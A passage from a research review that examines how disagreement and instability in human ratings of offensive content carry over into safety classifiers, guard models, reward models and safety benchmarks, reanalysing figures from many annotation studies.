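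A constant flip rate is also unrealistic. Raters are unlikely to overlook a vicious slur one time in five, so blatantly offensive texts will probably still score well above the 0.80 ceiling in the first table. The distortion should mainly affect borderline texts, sarcasm and unfamiliar dialects.

Flips are also not equally common in both directions. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, allow the rate to depend on the original label, and *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) proves that the learned probability then follows the formula with a and b. Menini and colleagues had tweets rated with and without the conversation, which gives a rough estimate of the rates. If the labels made with the conversation are correct, raters who saw tweets alone missed about 26% of the abusive ones and labelled about 12% of the others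 abusive. A classifier trained on their labels would learn 0.62p + 0.12, so a tweet would need p above 0.61 to score over 0.5. This estimate includes random flips, and it treats all tweets in a class alike, although swearing caused many of the errors.

The majority-vote results assume that raters answer independently of one another for a given text. This assumption fails when raters share instructions or see texts in the same order, so even a near-unanimous vote of a hundred raters may reflect a shared misreading.

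### What an experiment must hold fixed

To measure propagation, researchers need at least two sets of labels for the same texts, collected in the same way except for one difference, such as the instructions given to annotators. They must then train a model on each set. Other differences between the models can be mistaken for an effect of the labels or can hide one.

| What to hold fixed | What could go wrong otherwise |
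|---|---|
| Training texts or response pairs | One set may simply be more toxic |
| Rater pool, with raters assigned to conditions at random | Different people may explain the change |
| Ratings per text and aggregation rule | Larger panels magnify shifts near the boundary |
| Starting model, order of examples and training settings | Chance in training makes models differ |
| Test texts and their labels | The yardstick moves along with the model |

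*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) meets several of these requirements. It compared reward models trained on noisy and noiseless versions of 300,000 preference labels, 33.6% of which differed between the two versions. For each model size, the starting parameters, sequence of comparisons and evaluation data were the same in both conditions. An experiment that then uses the rewards to train a language model must also start from the same language model in both conditions, because Razin and colleagues show that a reward model can separate the likely responses of one language model well and those of another badly.

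Even a careful comparison needs a baseline for how much models vary by chance, which comes from training several models on identical labels with different random seeds. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) repeated each condition with five to ten seeds. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) used only one seed. Its reward model did better when every label was altered by one step than when three quarters of them were, probably by chance.

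The second baseline is a fresh set of ratings collected with the old instrument. Suppose models trained on two sets of ratings from the old instrument make different decisions on 5% of test comments, while models trained on ratings collected under the old and new instructions differ on 9%. Then roughly 4 of the 9 points are due to the change in instructions, and the other 5 would have appeared anyway. Without this baseline, random flips count as an effect of the change, the same problem that affected the experiments on conversational context.

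Researchers who simulate label changes need to match the kind of change they want to study. The "systematic shift" in *Beyond Binary Preferences* moves each altered label up or down with equal probability, so the changes largely cancel out over many labels. To imitate stricter instructions, the shift would have to go in the same direction for all labels, or for all labels on one kind of text.

Researchers should report more than the difference in accuracy, because accuracy can stay the same while a model flags different comments. A more direct measure is the change in the model's average score divided by the change in the share of "offensive" labels. If the share rises by 10 points and the average score by 8, 80% of the shift has propagated. Researchers should calculate this separately for each kind of text, since a rise for one dialect and a fall for another can cancel out overall. They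 should also count the decisions that change at the threshold in use, and include enough borderline texts, because decisions about obvious slurs and pleasantries would show almost no change.

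## How much of the instability reaches safety classifiers?

Training a classifier removes much of the disagreement between sets of labels, but a change in how a team collects ratings can still alter the classifier's decisions. In the most complete experiment, models trained on labels from five screen formats agreed with one another more than the labels did. The main exception was a format that seems to have changed which tweets raters called offensive, and that difference remained after training. Nearly all the evidence comes from models that are small and old by 2026 standards.

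### One set of tweets, five screen formats

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested how the design of the rating screen affects models trained on the ratings. They chose 3,000 tweets from the dataset of Davidson and colleagues and recruited 917 American crowd workers to rate them. The original raters had disagreed on 64% of these tweets. The new raters all read the same definitions and examples, and each was randomly assigned one of five screen formats. Some saw both questions on a single screen, some answered them on two screens per tweet, and some went through the whole batch once for each question. Three people rated each tweet in each format. Beck and colleagues later analysed these ratings for order effects.

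Across the formats, the raw label rates ranged from 26.8% to 33.5% for hate speech and from 51.6% to 59.0% for offensive language.

Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. If all of the roughly 9,000 ratings per format were independent, the 6.7-point gap for hate speech would be almost ten standard errors. Some raters are stricter than others, which makes the true standard error larger, but even if it were three times as large, the gap would be hard to attribute to chance. The evidence for smaller gaps is weaker. Kern and colleagues report a t-statistic of 5.93 for a 1.4-point difference in hate-speech labels between the two-screen formats. Treating the ratings as independent gives only about 2.1, and accounting for differences in rater strictness would lower it further.

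The direction of a format effect may not be stable either. The single screen produced the lowest rate of offensive labels in this experiment but the highest in the 2022 experiment by Beck and colleagues (40.0%, against 35.4% and 33.8% with two screens). A team therefore couldn't correct for the format by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

### Do the models agree more than the labels?

The researchers fine-tuned BERT on each format's labels for 2,250 of the tweets and tested it on the other 750. They kept the three ratings of each tweet separate instead of taking a majority vote, and trained ten models per format with different random seeds. The tweets and training settings were the same throughout.

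Alpha between formats, calculated on the majority label of each tweet's three raters, ranged from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech and from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language. It was generally higher between the predictions of the trained models, ranging from 0.75 to 0.84 for hate speech and from 0.68 to 0.90 for offensive language.

| Pairs of formats | Average alpha, labels | Average alpha, model predictions |
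|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, all pairs | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Offensive language, pairs without the single screen | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Offensive language, pairs with the single screen | 0.65 | 0.71 |

Alpha can be converted into a rough share of tweets. If p is the share of tweets that get the label, then

share of tweets that differ = (1 − alpha) × 2p(1 − p)

With p at about 0.3 for hate speech, the majority labels from two formats differed on about 20% of tweets, and the predictions from two models differed on about 9%.

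This comparison overstates how much training reduces instability, because a majority label depends on three people's answers about one tweet, while a prediction draws on thousands of ratings of other tweets. Models can also agree because they ignore the same distinctions. Two classifiers that flagged every slur and nothing else would have an alpha of 1, even if their raters disagreed about sarcasm.

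Kern and colleagues did not repeat any format with new raters, so the label figures mix the effects of changing the format and changing the raters. The two-screen formats are a rough substitute for a repeat, because they differ only in which question comes first and produced similar label rates. The majority labels from these two formats agreed at 0.54 for hate speech and 0.73 for offensive language, and formats with much less in common agreed about as well on average. Most of the disagreement between labels therefore probably comes from drawing three new raters, and such variation tends to average out in training.

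Majority labels for hate speech agreed least with those from the other formats when raters judged it in a second pass through the batch (0.49 on average, against 0.56 among the other four formats), perhaps because the raters were tired. Models trained on these labels also needed more tweets to reach an acceptable accuracy, although each point on that learning curve comes from a single training run. But with the full training set, their predictions agreed with those of the other models almost as well as the others agreed among themselves (0.78 against 0.80).

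The single screen behaved differently for offensive language. Its labels disagreed with the other formats' labels only a little more than those disagreed with each other, but training widened the difference. By the same conversion, pairs of models that included the single-screen one differed on about 14% of tweets, compared with about 6% for other pairs. If some single-screen raters treated "hateful" and "offensive" as alternatives, they would have left the "offensive" label off hateful tweets. A classifier could learn that shift because it would be shared and would affect a recognisable kind of tweet. Kern and colleagues offer similar explanations but could not tell from their data which were right.

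The same 184 single-screen raters appear in all four comparisons, so an unusual draw of raters could have produced this pattern. Some of the remaining differences between models may also come from chance in training, but the paper does not report how well two models trained on the same labels agree. It also does not report how many tweets each model flagged, which would have shown directly how much of the shift in label rates carried over.

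### No advantage on their own format

Kern and colleagues found that classifiers trained on labels from one format predicted new labels from that format no better than the other classifiers did. A classifier that had learned the peculiarities of its format should have done better. On test labels from all five formats combined, the classifiers' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on positive and on negative labels) ranged only from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech.

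The lack of an advantage is only weak evidence that the models learned nothing specific to their formats. Suppose that two models make different predictions on 9% of tweets, all of them close calls, and that 55% of raters using a model's own format agree with it on those tweets. Its accuracy would then be 10 percentage points higher than the other model's on those tweets, but only 0.9 points higher over the whole test set. With 750 test tweets and three ratings of each, the standard error of that difference would be at least 0.6 points, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect it.

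### Shifts that accuracy does not reveal

A later simulation on the same tweets shows how a classifier's scores can move while its accuracy hardly changes. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, invented two types of rater. For each tweet, they started from the share of real raters who had called it offensive. They lowered this share by β for the lenient type and raised it by β for the strict type, with β between 5 and 30 percentage points. The simulated population contained equal numbers of both types. In the most skewed pool, nine of every twelve raters were lenient, which changes the average rating by

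0.75 × (−β) + 0.25 × β = −0.5β

At the largest β, the share of "offensive" ratings falls by 15 points on tweets where neither type reaches 0% or 100%.

The team trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on ratings from each pool, using five random seeds. The gap between the model's scores and the original share of raters grew with β when the pool was skewed, but stayed flat when it was balanced. Duplicating the ratings of the under-represented strict raters reduced the gap to the level seen in the balanced pool. F1 scores barely differed between pools, so a developer who checked only F1 would have missed the effect of the rater mix.

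The hate-speech results were less clear. For part of the range of β, the model trained on the balanced pool had the worst calibration, possibly because the simulated percentages can't go below 0% or above 100%. If 5% of real raters called a tweet hateful and β is 20 points, the lenient type stops at 0% but the strict type rises to 25%. The balanced pool then averages 12.5% and the most skewed pool 6.25%, which is closer to the original 5%. When Eckman and colleagues kept only tweets on which 40% to 60% of real raters had said yes, skewed pools produced worse calibration for both labels. Real groups don't shift by the same amount on every tweet, so the simulation shows how a classifier responds to a shared shift but doesn't measure how large such shifts are.

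Ranking-based measures can completely hide a change in label rates. Pavlopoulos and colleagues trained BERT on Wikipedia comments that raters had seen either alone or with the previous comment. The set rated with the previous comment had about two and a half times as many toxic labels, but training on it gave an AUC of 73.5%, compared with 75.9% for the other set, a difference within the margin of error. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so if one model gave every comment two and a half times the score that another did, both would have the same AUC but could flag very different numbers of comments at a fixed threshold.

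### Asking about features or about the rule

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) varied the question put to raters and reported the effect on a model's decisions. One of its four datasets contains 2,000 online comments. For each comment, 20 raters said whether three features, such as obscene language, were present, and the researchers counted a violation if a rater ticked any of them. Another 20 raters saw a forum rule that banned the same features and said directly whether the comment broke it. The first method produced more violations in all four datasets, although in principle the two should give the same answer. For comments, the average difference was less than 8 percentage points.

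The team trained ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, on each set of labels and tested both versions against direct judgments about the rule. The version trained on feature labels produced more false positives. Training it on direct judgments instead improved accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to the larger BERT model with the same feature labels improved it by only 2.1%. Accuracy on the comments varied considerably between training runs, and the gap was not statistically significant in every test.

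A shift of less than 8 points in the ratings seems to have become one of about 14 points in the predictions. The rate of predicted violations differed between the two versions by 13.5 points among comments that mention men and by 14.6 points among comments that mention women, though these comments may not be typical of the whole dataset. A threshold magnifies a shift in this way when many texts lie close to it.

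Balagopalan and colleagues think that raters asked to judge a violation gave writers the benefit of the doubt, since a wrong answer could harm someone. Missing context probably doesn't explain the gap, because telling the first group that the aim was to identify respectful comments did not close it. Mistaken ticks could explain part of it, though. Ticking any one of the three features was enough to count as a violation, so if raters ticked each feature by mistake 3% of the time, independently, almost 9% of harmless comments would have been marked as violations.

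### Classifiers trained on different rater pools

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues asked three pools of American raters to judge the same 25,500 news comments from Civil Comments. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and the control pool was neither. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest mentioned neither. Five people from each pool rated every comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". The researchers then trained one BERT model on each pool's ratings and tested the models on Civil Comments, a set of synthetic sentences, and HateCheck, a collection of test cases for hate-speech classifiers. All three models did well on the synthetic sentences.

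| Compared with the control pool | African American pool | LGBTQ pool |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a toxic rating | 1% higher (not significant) | 4.5% higher |
| Comments with mean ratings at least one point apart | 12.4% | 12.5% |
| Model's AUC on HateCheck | 3.7 points lower | 4.6 points higher |
| Model's AUC on Civil Comments | 1.1 points higher | 3.4 points lower |
| Score gaps in published examples of the largest disagreements | About 0.2 to 0.3 | About 0.3 to 0.4 |

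The pools hardly differed in overall strictness, because their disagreements on individual comments went in both directions about equally. Many of those disagreements may be due to chance. If raters' scores for a comment have a standard deviation of one point, the average scores of two five-person panels from the same pool would differ by at least one point on about 11% of comments. Better evidence of real group differences is that 71% of the comments with large gaps mentioned one of the two groups, compared with about half of the comments with no gap.

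The models' AUCs differ by more than the small odds ratios would suggest, but Goyal and colleagues report only one AUC for each model and test set. Repeated training runs would be needed to tell how much of a three- or four-point gap is due to the raters. The ranking also depends on the test set, since the model trained on the LGBTQ pool's ratings did best on HateCheck and worst on Civil Comments, whose test labels came from ordinary raters.

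Such a gap could affect whether a writer's comment is flagged. One commenter who supported LGBT people wrote that they "object to the notion that gay marriage is a sin". The model trained on the control pool's ratings gave this comment a toxicity score of 0.52, and the one trained on the LGBTQ pool's ratings gave it 0.12. At a threshold of 0.5, the models would classify five of the eight published examples differently, but no example reaches 0.8 in either model. These are extreme cases, since the researchers picked the comments about the relevant group on which the models disagreed most. The raters were sometimes even more divided than the models, and all five in one pool called some comments toxic that none of the five in another pool did.

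Goyal and colleagues also tested how well the models separated harmless comments containing an identity term from toxic comments without it. The model trained on the LGBTQ pool's ratings did better than the control model for "queer" and "homosexual", and slightly better for "gay". That fits the idea that these raters know which uses are harmless. However, both specialised models also did better than the control for "muslim", a group that neither pool represented, so some of the changes may be unrelated to the raters' identities.

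An earlier experiment found that the choice of raters for the training data had almost no effect. In *Like trainer, like bot?* (2017), Binns, Veale and colleagues separated ratings of Wikipedia comments by the rater's gender. Women's toxicity scores were on average 0.043 points lower than men's on a five-option scale, and women agreed with one another slightly less (alpha of 0.468, against 0.494 for men). The team trained ten classifiers on women's ratings and ten on men's, all logistic regressions based on the words and word pairs in each comment. The table gives the share of toxic comments that the classifiers caught.

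| Labels used for training | Tested on women's labels | Tested on men's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Women's | 43% | 47% |
| Men's | 42% | 46% |

Changing the test labels made a difference of four points, compared with one point for changing the training labels. As in the format experiment, the classifiers had no clear advantage on labels from their own group. In Binns and colleagues' figures, both kinds of classifier missed more of the comments that women found toxic, and they cleared harmless comments about equally well for both groups. Binns and colleagues nevertheless conclude that both kinds made the opposite error, wrongly flagging more speech that women found acceptable.

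Even the four-point gap may come mostly from having fewer women raters and have little to do with women's views. About 29% of the raters were women and 56% were men, so a comment with ten ratings would typically have about three from women and five or six from men. The researchers drew ten ratings per comment from each group with replacement, which repeats answers without adding information. Women's average scores were therefore noisier, and noisy test labels are harder to predict. Noise in training could also help explain why offensive words tended to have less weight in the classifiers trained on women's ratings. Classifiers trained on a mixture of men's and women's ratings caught more toxic comments on every test set, perhaps because their labels drew on more people.

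Other characteristics of raters may matter more than gender. *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics* (Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh, 2020) found significant differences in performance between classifiers trained on ratings from groups that differed in first language, age or education.

### Guard models built on large language models

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a guard model on human labels collected in different screen formats. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) reuses the 3,000 tweets but has language models rate them. The BERT model that Kern and colleagues used has about 110 million parameters, while guard models commonly have billions and take a written policy as input along with the text. The effect of these differences is hard to predict. A model that can already apply a policy might be less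 influenced by odd labels, but a model that recognises finer distinctions between texts could also learn more of the errors that affect only one kind of text.

*ModelCitizens* provides the closest available test. It compares two versions of an eight-billion-parameter language model, one trained on labels from members of the targeted groups and the other on labels from outsiders. The version trained on group members' labels was 2.9 percentage points more accurate, a net gain of about 19 of the 669 test posts. The paper gives no error bars. If the two versions disagreed on 15% of the posts, the standard error of the gain would be about 1.5 points, so the improvement is probably real but far from certain. The versions may have disagreed on many more than 19 posts, since 19 is only the net gain.

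A first experiment on guard models would need no new ratings, because the format data and Goyal and colleagues' 382,500 ratings are both public. Researchers could fine-tune a separate guard model on each format's labels and measure how often the models disagree. They could then split the 15 people who rated each batch of tweets into five random groups, regardless of the format they had used, and fine-tune a model on each group's labels. The disagreement between these models would measure the effect of rater choice and chance in training, and any extra disagreement between the first set of models would be due to the format.

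## What do test scores mean when the test labels are unstable?

A test score measures how often a classifier matches the labels in a test set. People may agree with the classifier much less often, because a single label per text leaves out the raters who were outvoted.

Suppose that raters are unanimous on half the texts in a test set and split 60 to 40 on the other half. A classifier that always gives the majority's answer scores 100% against the majority labels, but a randomly chosen rater would agree with it only 80% of the time:

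0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80%

Because the raters disagree, no classifier that gives one answer per text can score above 80%. Ordinary test scores have a ceiling too, since each test label usually comes from a handful of raters. If people split 60 to 40 on a text, a panel of three produces the minority's answer 35% of the time, and a classifier that gives the majority's answer is then marked wrong.

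| Raters behind each test label | Expected score of a classifier that always gives the whole pool's majority answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 82% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 25 | 92% |

### Scoring against settled opinions

Some of the 40% who disagree may have misread the text or might answer differently tomorrow. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) introduces a correction that tries to remove misreadings and inconsistent answers while keeping real differences of opinion. It scores a classifier against each rater's "primary label", the answer the rater would give most often if they could judge the text many times without remembering earlier answers.

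The first step is to estimate how often raters depart from their primary label. If they do so with probability e, two answers from one rater differ with probability 2e(1 − e). If r is the share of repeated ratings that changed, then

e = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Jigsaw's public toxicity dataset contains 100,696 repeated ratings. Gordon and colleagues grouped the comments by the share of raters who called them toxic, because people probably waver more on contested comments. Among comments that 55% to 60% of raters called toxic, 29.1% of repeated ratings changed, so e is about 0.18. For datasets without repeats, they predict each rater's answers from those of similar raters and count the prediction errors as flips.

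The second step runs the formula for random flips backwards:

settled share = (observed share − e) / (1 − 2e)

If six of ten raters called a comment toxic, the settled share is (0.60 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352), or about 65%. The paper's worked example gives 54% toxic and 28% not toxic, which does not follow from its equation. Finally, the team draws about ten labels per comment from the corrected split and scores the classifier against all of them.

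The table shows the effect on an imaginary perfect classifier, which always gives the majority's answer, and on a real one that used a popular design from Jigsaw's competition. Precision is the share of flags that match a "toxic" label, and recall is the share of "toxic" labels that the classifier catches.

| Classifier and test labels | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, majority labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
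| Perfect, estimated primary labels | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Real, majority labels | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Real, estimated primary labels | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

The perfect classifier's recall of 0.49 means that about half of all settled "toxic" opinions came from raters whom the majority outvoted. On tasks with clearer answers, a perfect classifier's accuracy fell much less, to 91.1% for recognising objects in images and 99.7% for identifying which sense of a word a sentence uses.

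Gordon and colleagues emphasise in their abstract that the correction lowers the AUC from 0.95 to 0.73, but that comparison exaggerates the loss. AUC normally measures how well a classifier ranks texts, and the perfect classifier here answers only yes or no. Suppose that 70% of comments seem toxic to nobody, another 20% seem toxic to 30% of raters, and the last 10% seem toxic to 80% of raters. A classifier that gives the majority's yes or no has an AUC of 0.77 against individual opinions, while one that scores each comment by the share of raters who find it toxic reaches 0.95. Gordon and colleagues insist on a single decision because a platform must eventually remove a comment or leave it up, which is a good reason to look at precision and recall instead of AUC. The real classifier and the perfect one have nearly the same corrected AUC, but the real one's precision is 26 points lower.

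A test of the method used 2,662 cases in which a rater had judged the same comment at least three times, and treated the most frequent answer as that rater's primary label. The correction brought AUC 35.5% closer to its value on these primary labels and accuracy 27.4% closer, so most of the error remained. The method also assumes that all raters of similarly contested comments flip their labels equally often. If the estimated flip rate exceeds the share of raters in a minority, the correction deletes the minority's labels, even if its members would never change their minds.

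The classifier scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the ceiling comes from the ratings, so it would also limit a better model. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) later changed the classifier itself, using a method that lets the operator choose whose judgments determine the output.

### When a rater would accept either answer

Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no credit for an answer that a rater might accept but did not give as their primary label. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examine this problem for automated judges, language models that rate texts in place of people. Developers usually pick the judge that best matches human labels, but the raters often had to choose one option even if they found two reasonable.

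Suppose 30% of raters choose "toxic" for a comment and 70% choose "not toxic". If nobody in the second group would also have accepted "toxic", then 30% of raters consider that answer reasonable. If three in ten of them would have accepted it, the figure is

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 51%

If a platform removed comments that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic, it would keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second, even though the ratings it collected would be identical.

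Language models also differ in how they handle this choice. When a model judging the fluency of summaries answered "no", the estimated chance that it would also have accepted "yes" ranged from about 10% to 53%, depending on the model. A model can therefore match people's forced choices and still disagree with them about which answers are acceptable.

Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges chosen by the usual comparison performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by comparing all the answers each side found reasonable. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), reports 34% for toxicity ratings of Civil Comments, with five models.

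These percentages show how badly the usual comparison can fail, but not how it typically performs. The human datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate which other answers people would have accepted. When they assumed that fewer than about 20% to 30% of "no" answers concealed an acceptable "yes", the best measure based on forced choices did almost as well as their own. Collecting both forced choices and all acceptable answers for a sample of 100 worked nearly as well as collecting both for the whole dataset, and a clearly defined "maybe" option can avoid the problem altogether.

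### Relabelling difficult prompts

A direct way to check a dataset's labels is to have new people judge the same items. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) did this for 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset used to train guard models. Six university students judged whether each prompt was harmful, without seeing the original label, and wrote a sentence about what the user wanted. The resulting dataset is AIMS.

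More than one student labelled 225 of the prompts, and on these the students agreed with a kappa of 0.55 after the team reduced their four-point scale to "safe" or "harmful". The students' labels matched the original labels for 72.5% of prompts. The students relabelled 15.2% of prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe.

Most of the 27.5% mismatch could come from ordinary disagreement between labellers, so it does not show that over a quarter of the original labels were wrong. If safe and harmful labels were about equally common, a kappa of 0.55 implies that two students would have disagreed on about 22% of prompts. About four fifths of the mismatches might therefore have appeared even if another student had supplied the original labels. The rest suggests a real difference between the students and the original labelling, particularly for adversarial prompts, which disguise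 what the user wants. The students changed 18.7% of these from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of other prompts.

The figures also don't apply to WildGuardMix as a whole, because Ferrao and colleagues deliberately chose difficult prompts. They trained three classifiers on a tenth of the training data and selected prompts from the rest to which the classifiers gave an average probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. They write in an appendix that the prompts came from a strong guard model's errors, but this procedure selects prompts on which the classifiers were unsure, whether or not they were right. Agreement would probably have been lower if the team had not removed 11.4% of the ratings, mostly because the students had flagged the prompts as too ambiguous to label.

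Ferrao and colleagues also trained a guard model on each set of labels for the same prompts. Its average F1 on other safety tests was 0.800 with the original labels and 0.811 with the students' labels. They conclude that the new labels are better for training. The gain is only 1.1 points, though, and the 95% confidence intervals they report for two other models extend about 1.2 points in each direction.

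### Who checked the safety benchmarks?

AIMS at least reports how many people judged its prompts and how often they agreed. The benchmarks that rank reward models come with much less information about their safety labels. *RewardBench* (2024) gives a reward model two responses to each prompt and assumes that a good model will choose the verified one "100% of the time". Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), has 450 safety prompts, each with one correct response and three incorrect ones. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) was still testing reward models on both benchmarks in mid-2026.

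GPT-4o made the first judgments for the safety part of RewardBench 2, following written rubrics. Malik and colleagues say they then verified every example by hand. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, say that roughly half were verified by hand, although Sander Land is an author of both papers. Land and Bikel list the safety labels of the original RewardBench as manually checked and those of a third benchmark, RM-Bench, as human-verified. None of these descriptions includes the number of people who checked each item or how often they agreed.

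Those numbers would matter for an item like the example Malik and colleagues give, in which a user asks how to build a homemade tattoo gun. The benchmark counts three helpful answers as wrong and a refusal, which cites infection and scarring, as correct, but plenty of people would presumably consider the instructions acceptable.

Land and Bikel looked for bad labels by comparing the answers of 114 models. Stronger models normally match an item's label more often than weaker ones do, so if they match it less often, the label may be wrong. This method flagged 4% of the safety items it analysed in RewardBench, 7% in RewardBench 2 and 5% to 6% in RM-Bench. Across all the benchmarks in the audit, GPT-5.4 judged 81% of flagged items to be mislabelled or to have no single best answer, compared with 3% of unflagged items. No new panel of people rated the items, and the method would miss a disputed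 refusal that all strong models endorse.

If most of the audit's flags in RewardBench 2 are right, a reward model that always chose the better response would score around 93% or 94% on safety, yet several models score above 96%. One of them, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, matched 78% of the labels flagged as wrong, while its peers matched 38%. Land and Bikel suspect that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers tuned it to them, but they could not inspect the data to check. They also note that ambiguous items can be acceptable for training, where noise averages out, but are poor test items because each label counts as the truth.

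### What can a lead of three points show?

Suppose classifiers A and B disagree on 80 of 1,000 test texts. A matches the majority label on 55 of these and B on the other 25, so A leads by three percentage points. The standard error of the lead is about 0.9 points, so A would very likely lead on another sample of texts labelled the same way.

Whether people would notice the difference depends on how divided they are over those 80 texts. If a share q of raters agrees with the majority on each one, then

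lead in agreement with individual raters = lead on majority labels × (2q − 1)

A keeps its three-point lead if raters are unanimous, but the lead shrinks to 0.6 points if they split 60 to 40. If new panels of three relabelled the 80 texts with that split, A's lead would average 0.9 points, and B would come out ahead about one time in eight. Classifiers tend to disagree on borderline texts, so the 60–40 split may be closer to what happens in practice.

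Small leads are common among guard models. In the comparison by Ferrao and colleagues, the four best existing guard models had average F1 scores between 0.804 and 0.809, which is too close to rank them. The gaps are larger on individual tests, but the order changes from test to test. WildGuard beats Nemotron Safety on XSTest, which checks for needless refusals (0.945 to 0.851), but loses on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots (0.652 to 0.733). Classifiers with similar scores can also make different decisions, as did those that Kern and colleagues trained on labels collected with different screen formats.

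A developer can learn more from a small lead by keeping the individual ratings, reporting results separately for unanimous and divided texts, and collecting more ratings per text. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) looked for the smallest total number of ratings that could distinguish two systems. For one toxicity dataset, the minimum was 500 to 1,250, depending on the measure, and used 50 ratings per text on two of the three measures. For HS-Brexit, a hate-speech dataset, it was 10,000 to 20,000, with 50 to 100 per text. DICES and PluriHarms have that many raters per item, but few other datasets of offensiveness ratings do.

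## How much of the instability reaches reward models?

Few experiments have directly tested how real unstable ratings affect reward models. Most instead flip some labels at random in an existing preference dataset and train the model again. Flipping up to 30% of the labels usually reduces the model's accuracy modestly, although its scores move closer together and its preferred response changes in many pairs. If raters' judgments shifted in the same direction, this could do more damage with far fewer altered labels, but few experiments have tested such a shift.

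### One choice per pair

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that public preference datasets usually record a single choice for each pair of responses. They calculate that if opinion is fairly divided, it takes 28 to 97 ratings per pair to estimate, within 10 percentage points, the share of raters who prefer one response over the other. HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from Anthropic, has 160,800 training pairs, so even 28 ratings of each would require about 4.5 million ratings.

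Until recently, datasets with several raters per pair included only the combined label. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) released the individual ratings behind two of them, MultiPref (10,000 pairs, four raters per pair) and HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs, three to five raters per pair). Each rating of a pair comes from a different person, so the data show how much raters disagree but not how often one rater would change their answer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang and Milli, 2025) describes a dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons from five countries, which would let researchers train a separate reward model for each country. Ghafouri and colleagues looked in existing data for raters who contradicted themselves, but did not train a reward model to see the effect.

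Asking raters to explain a choice is a poor substitute for having them make it again. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 crowd workers each compare 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the response the rater had rejected as their choice and asked them to justify it. Raters objected in only 9% of these 200 cases. One rater had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus, then praised the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

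The raters had already made their real choices and could no longer see the two responses side by side, so the remaining 91% is not a flip rate. But it means that a fluent justification is weak evidence of a settled preference. The raters' real choices matched the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### What raters disagree about

Zhang and colleagues count a pair as contested if raters preferred different responses, unless all the preferences were slight. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs are contested. They read samples of these pairs and sorted the likely causes of disagreement into ten categories. A pair can have more than one cause.

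| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Choice between two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Choice between refusing and complying | 5% | 4% |
| What the chatbot is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

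Disputes over refusals are the closest to offensiveness rating. One prompt asks why Latinos are privileged. The first response says that Latinos, like everyone, can experience both privilege and oppression, while the second apologises and rejects the premise. Raters have to decide which is the better way to handle an offensive question, though neither response is itself offensive. Such disputes are common in MultiPref, which includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, and almost absent from HelpSteer2.

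Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than error. Their categories show what raters could reasonably have disagreed about, but not whether a rater who chose the shorter answer would choose it again. When Abercrombie and colleagues had raters repeat offensive-language ratings, individual raters' inconsistency with their own earlier ratings was large enough to account for most of the disagreement between raters. Taste in chatbot answers may be steadier, but nobody can tell from one rating per person.

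### Contested pairs get decisive scores

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that the models did not give similar scores to two contested responses. A model that had learned how divided people are would have done so. The table shows the average probability that each model's scores imply for its own preferred response, where 0.50 means no preference.

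| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Contested | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Contested, with strong preferences on both sides | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
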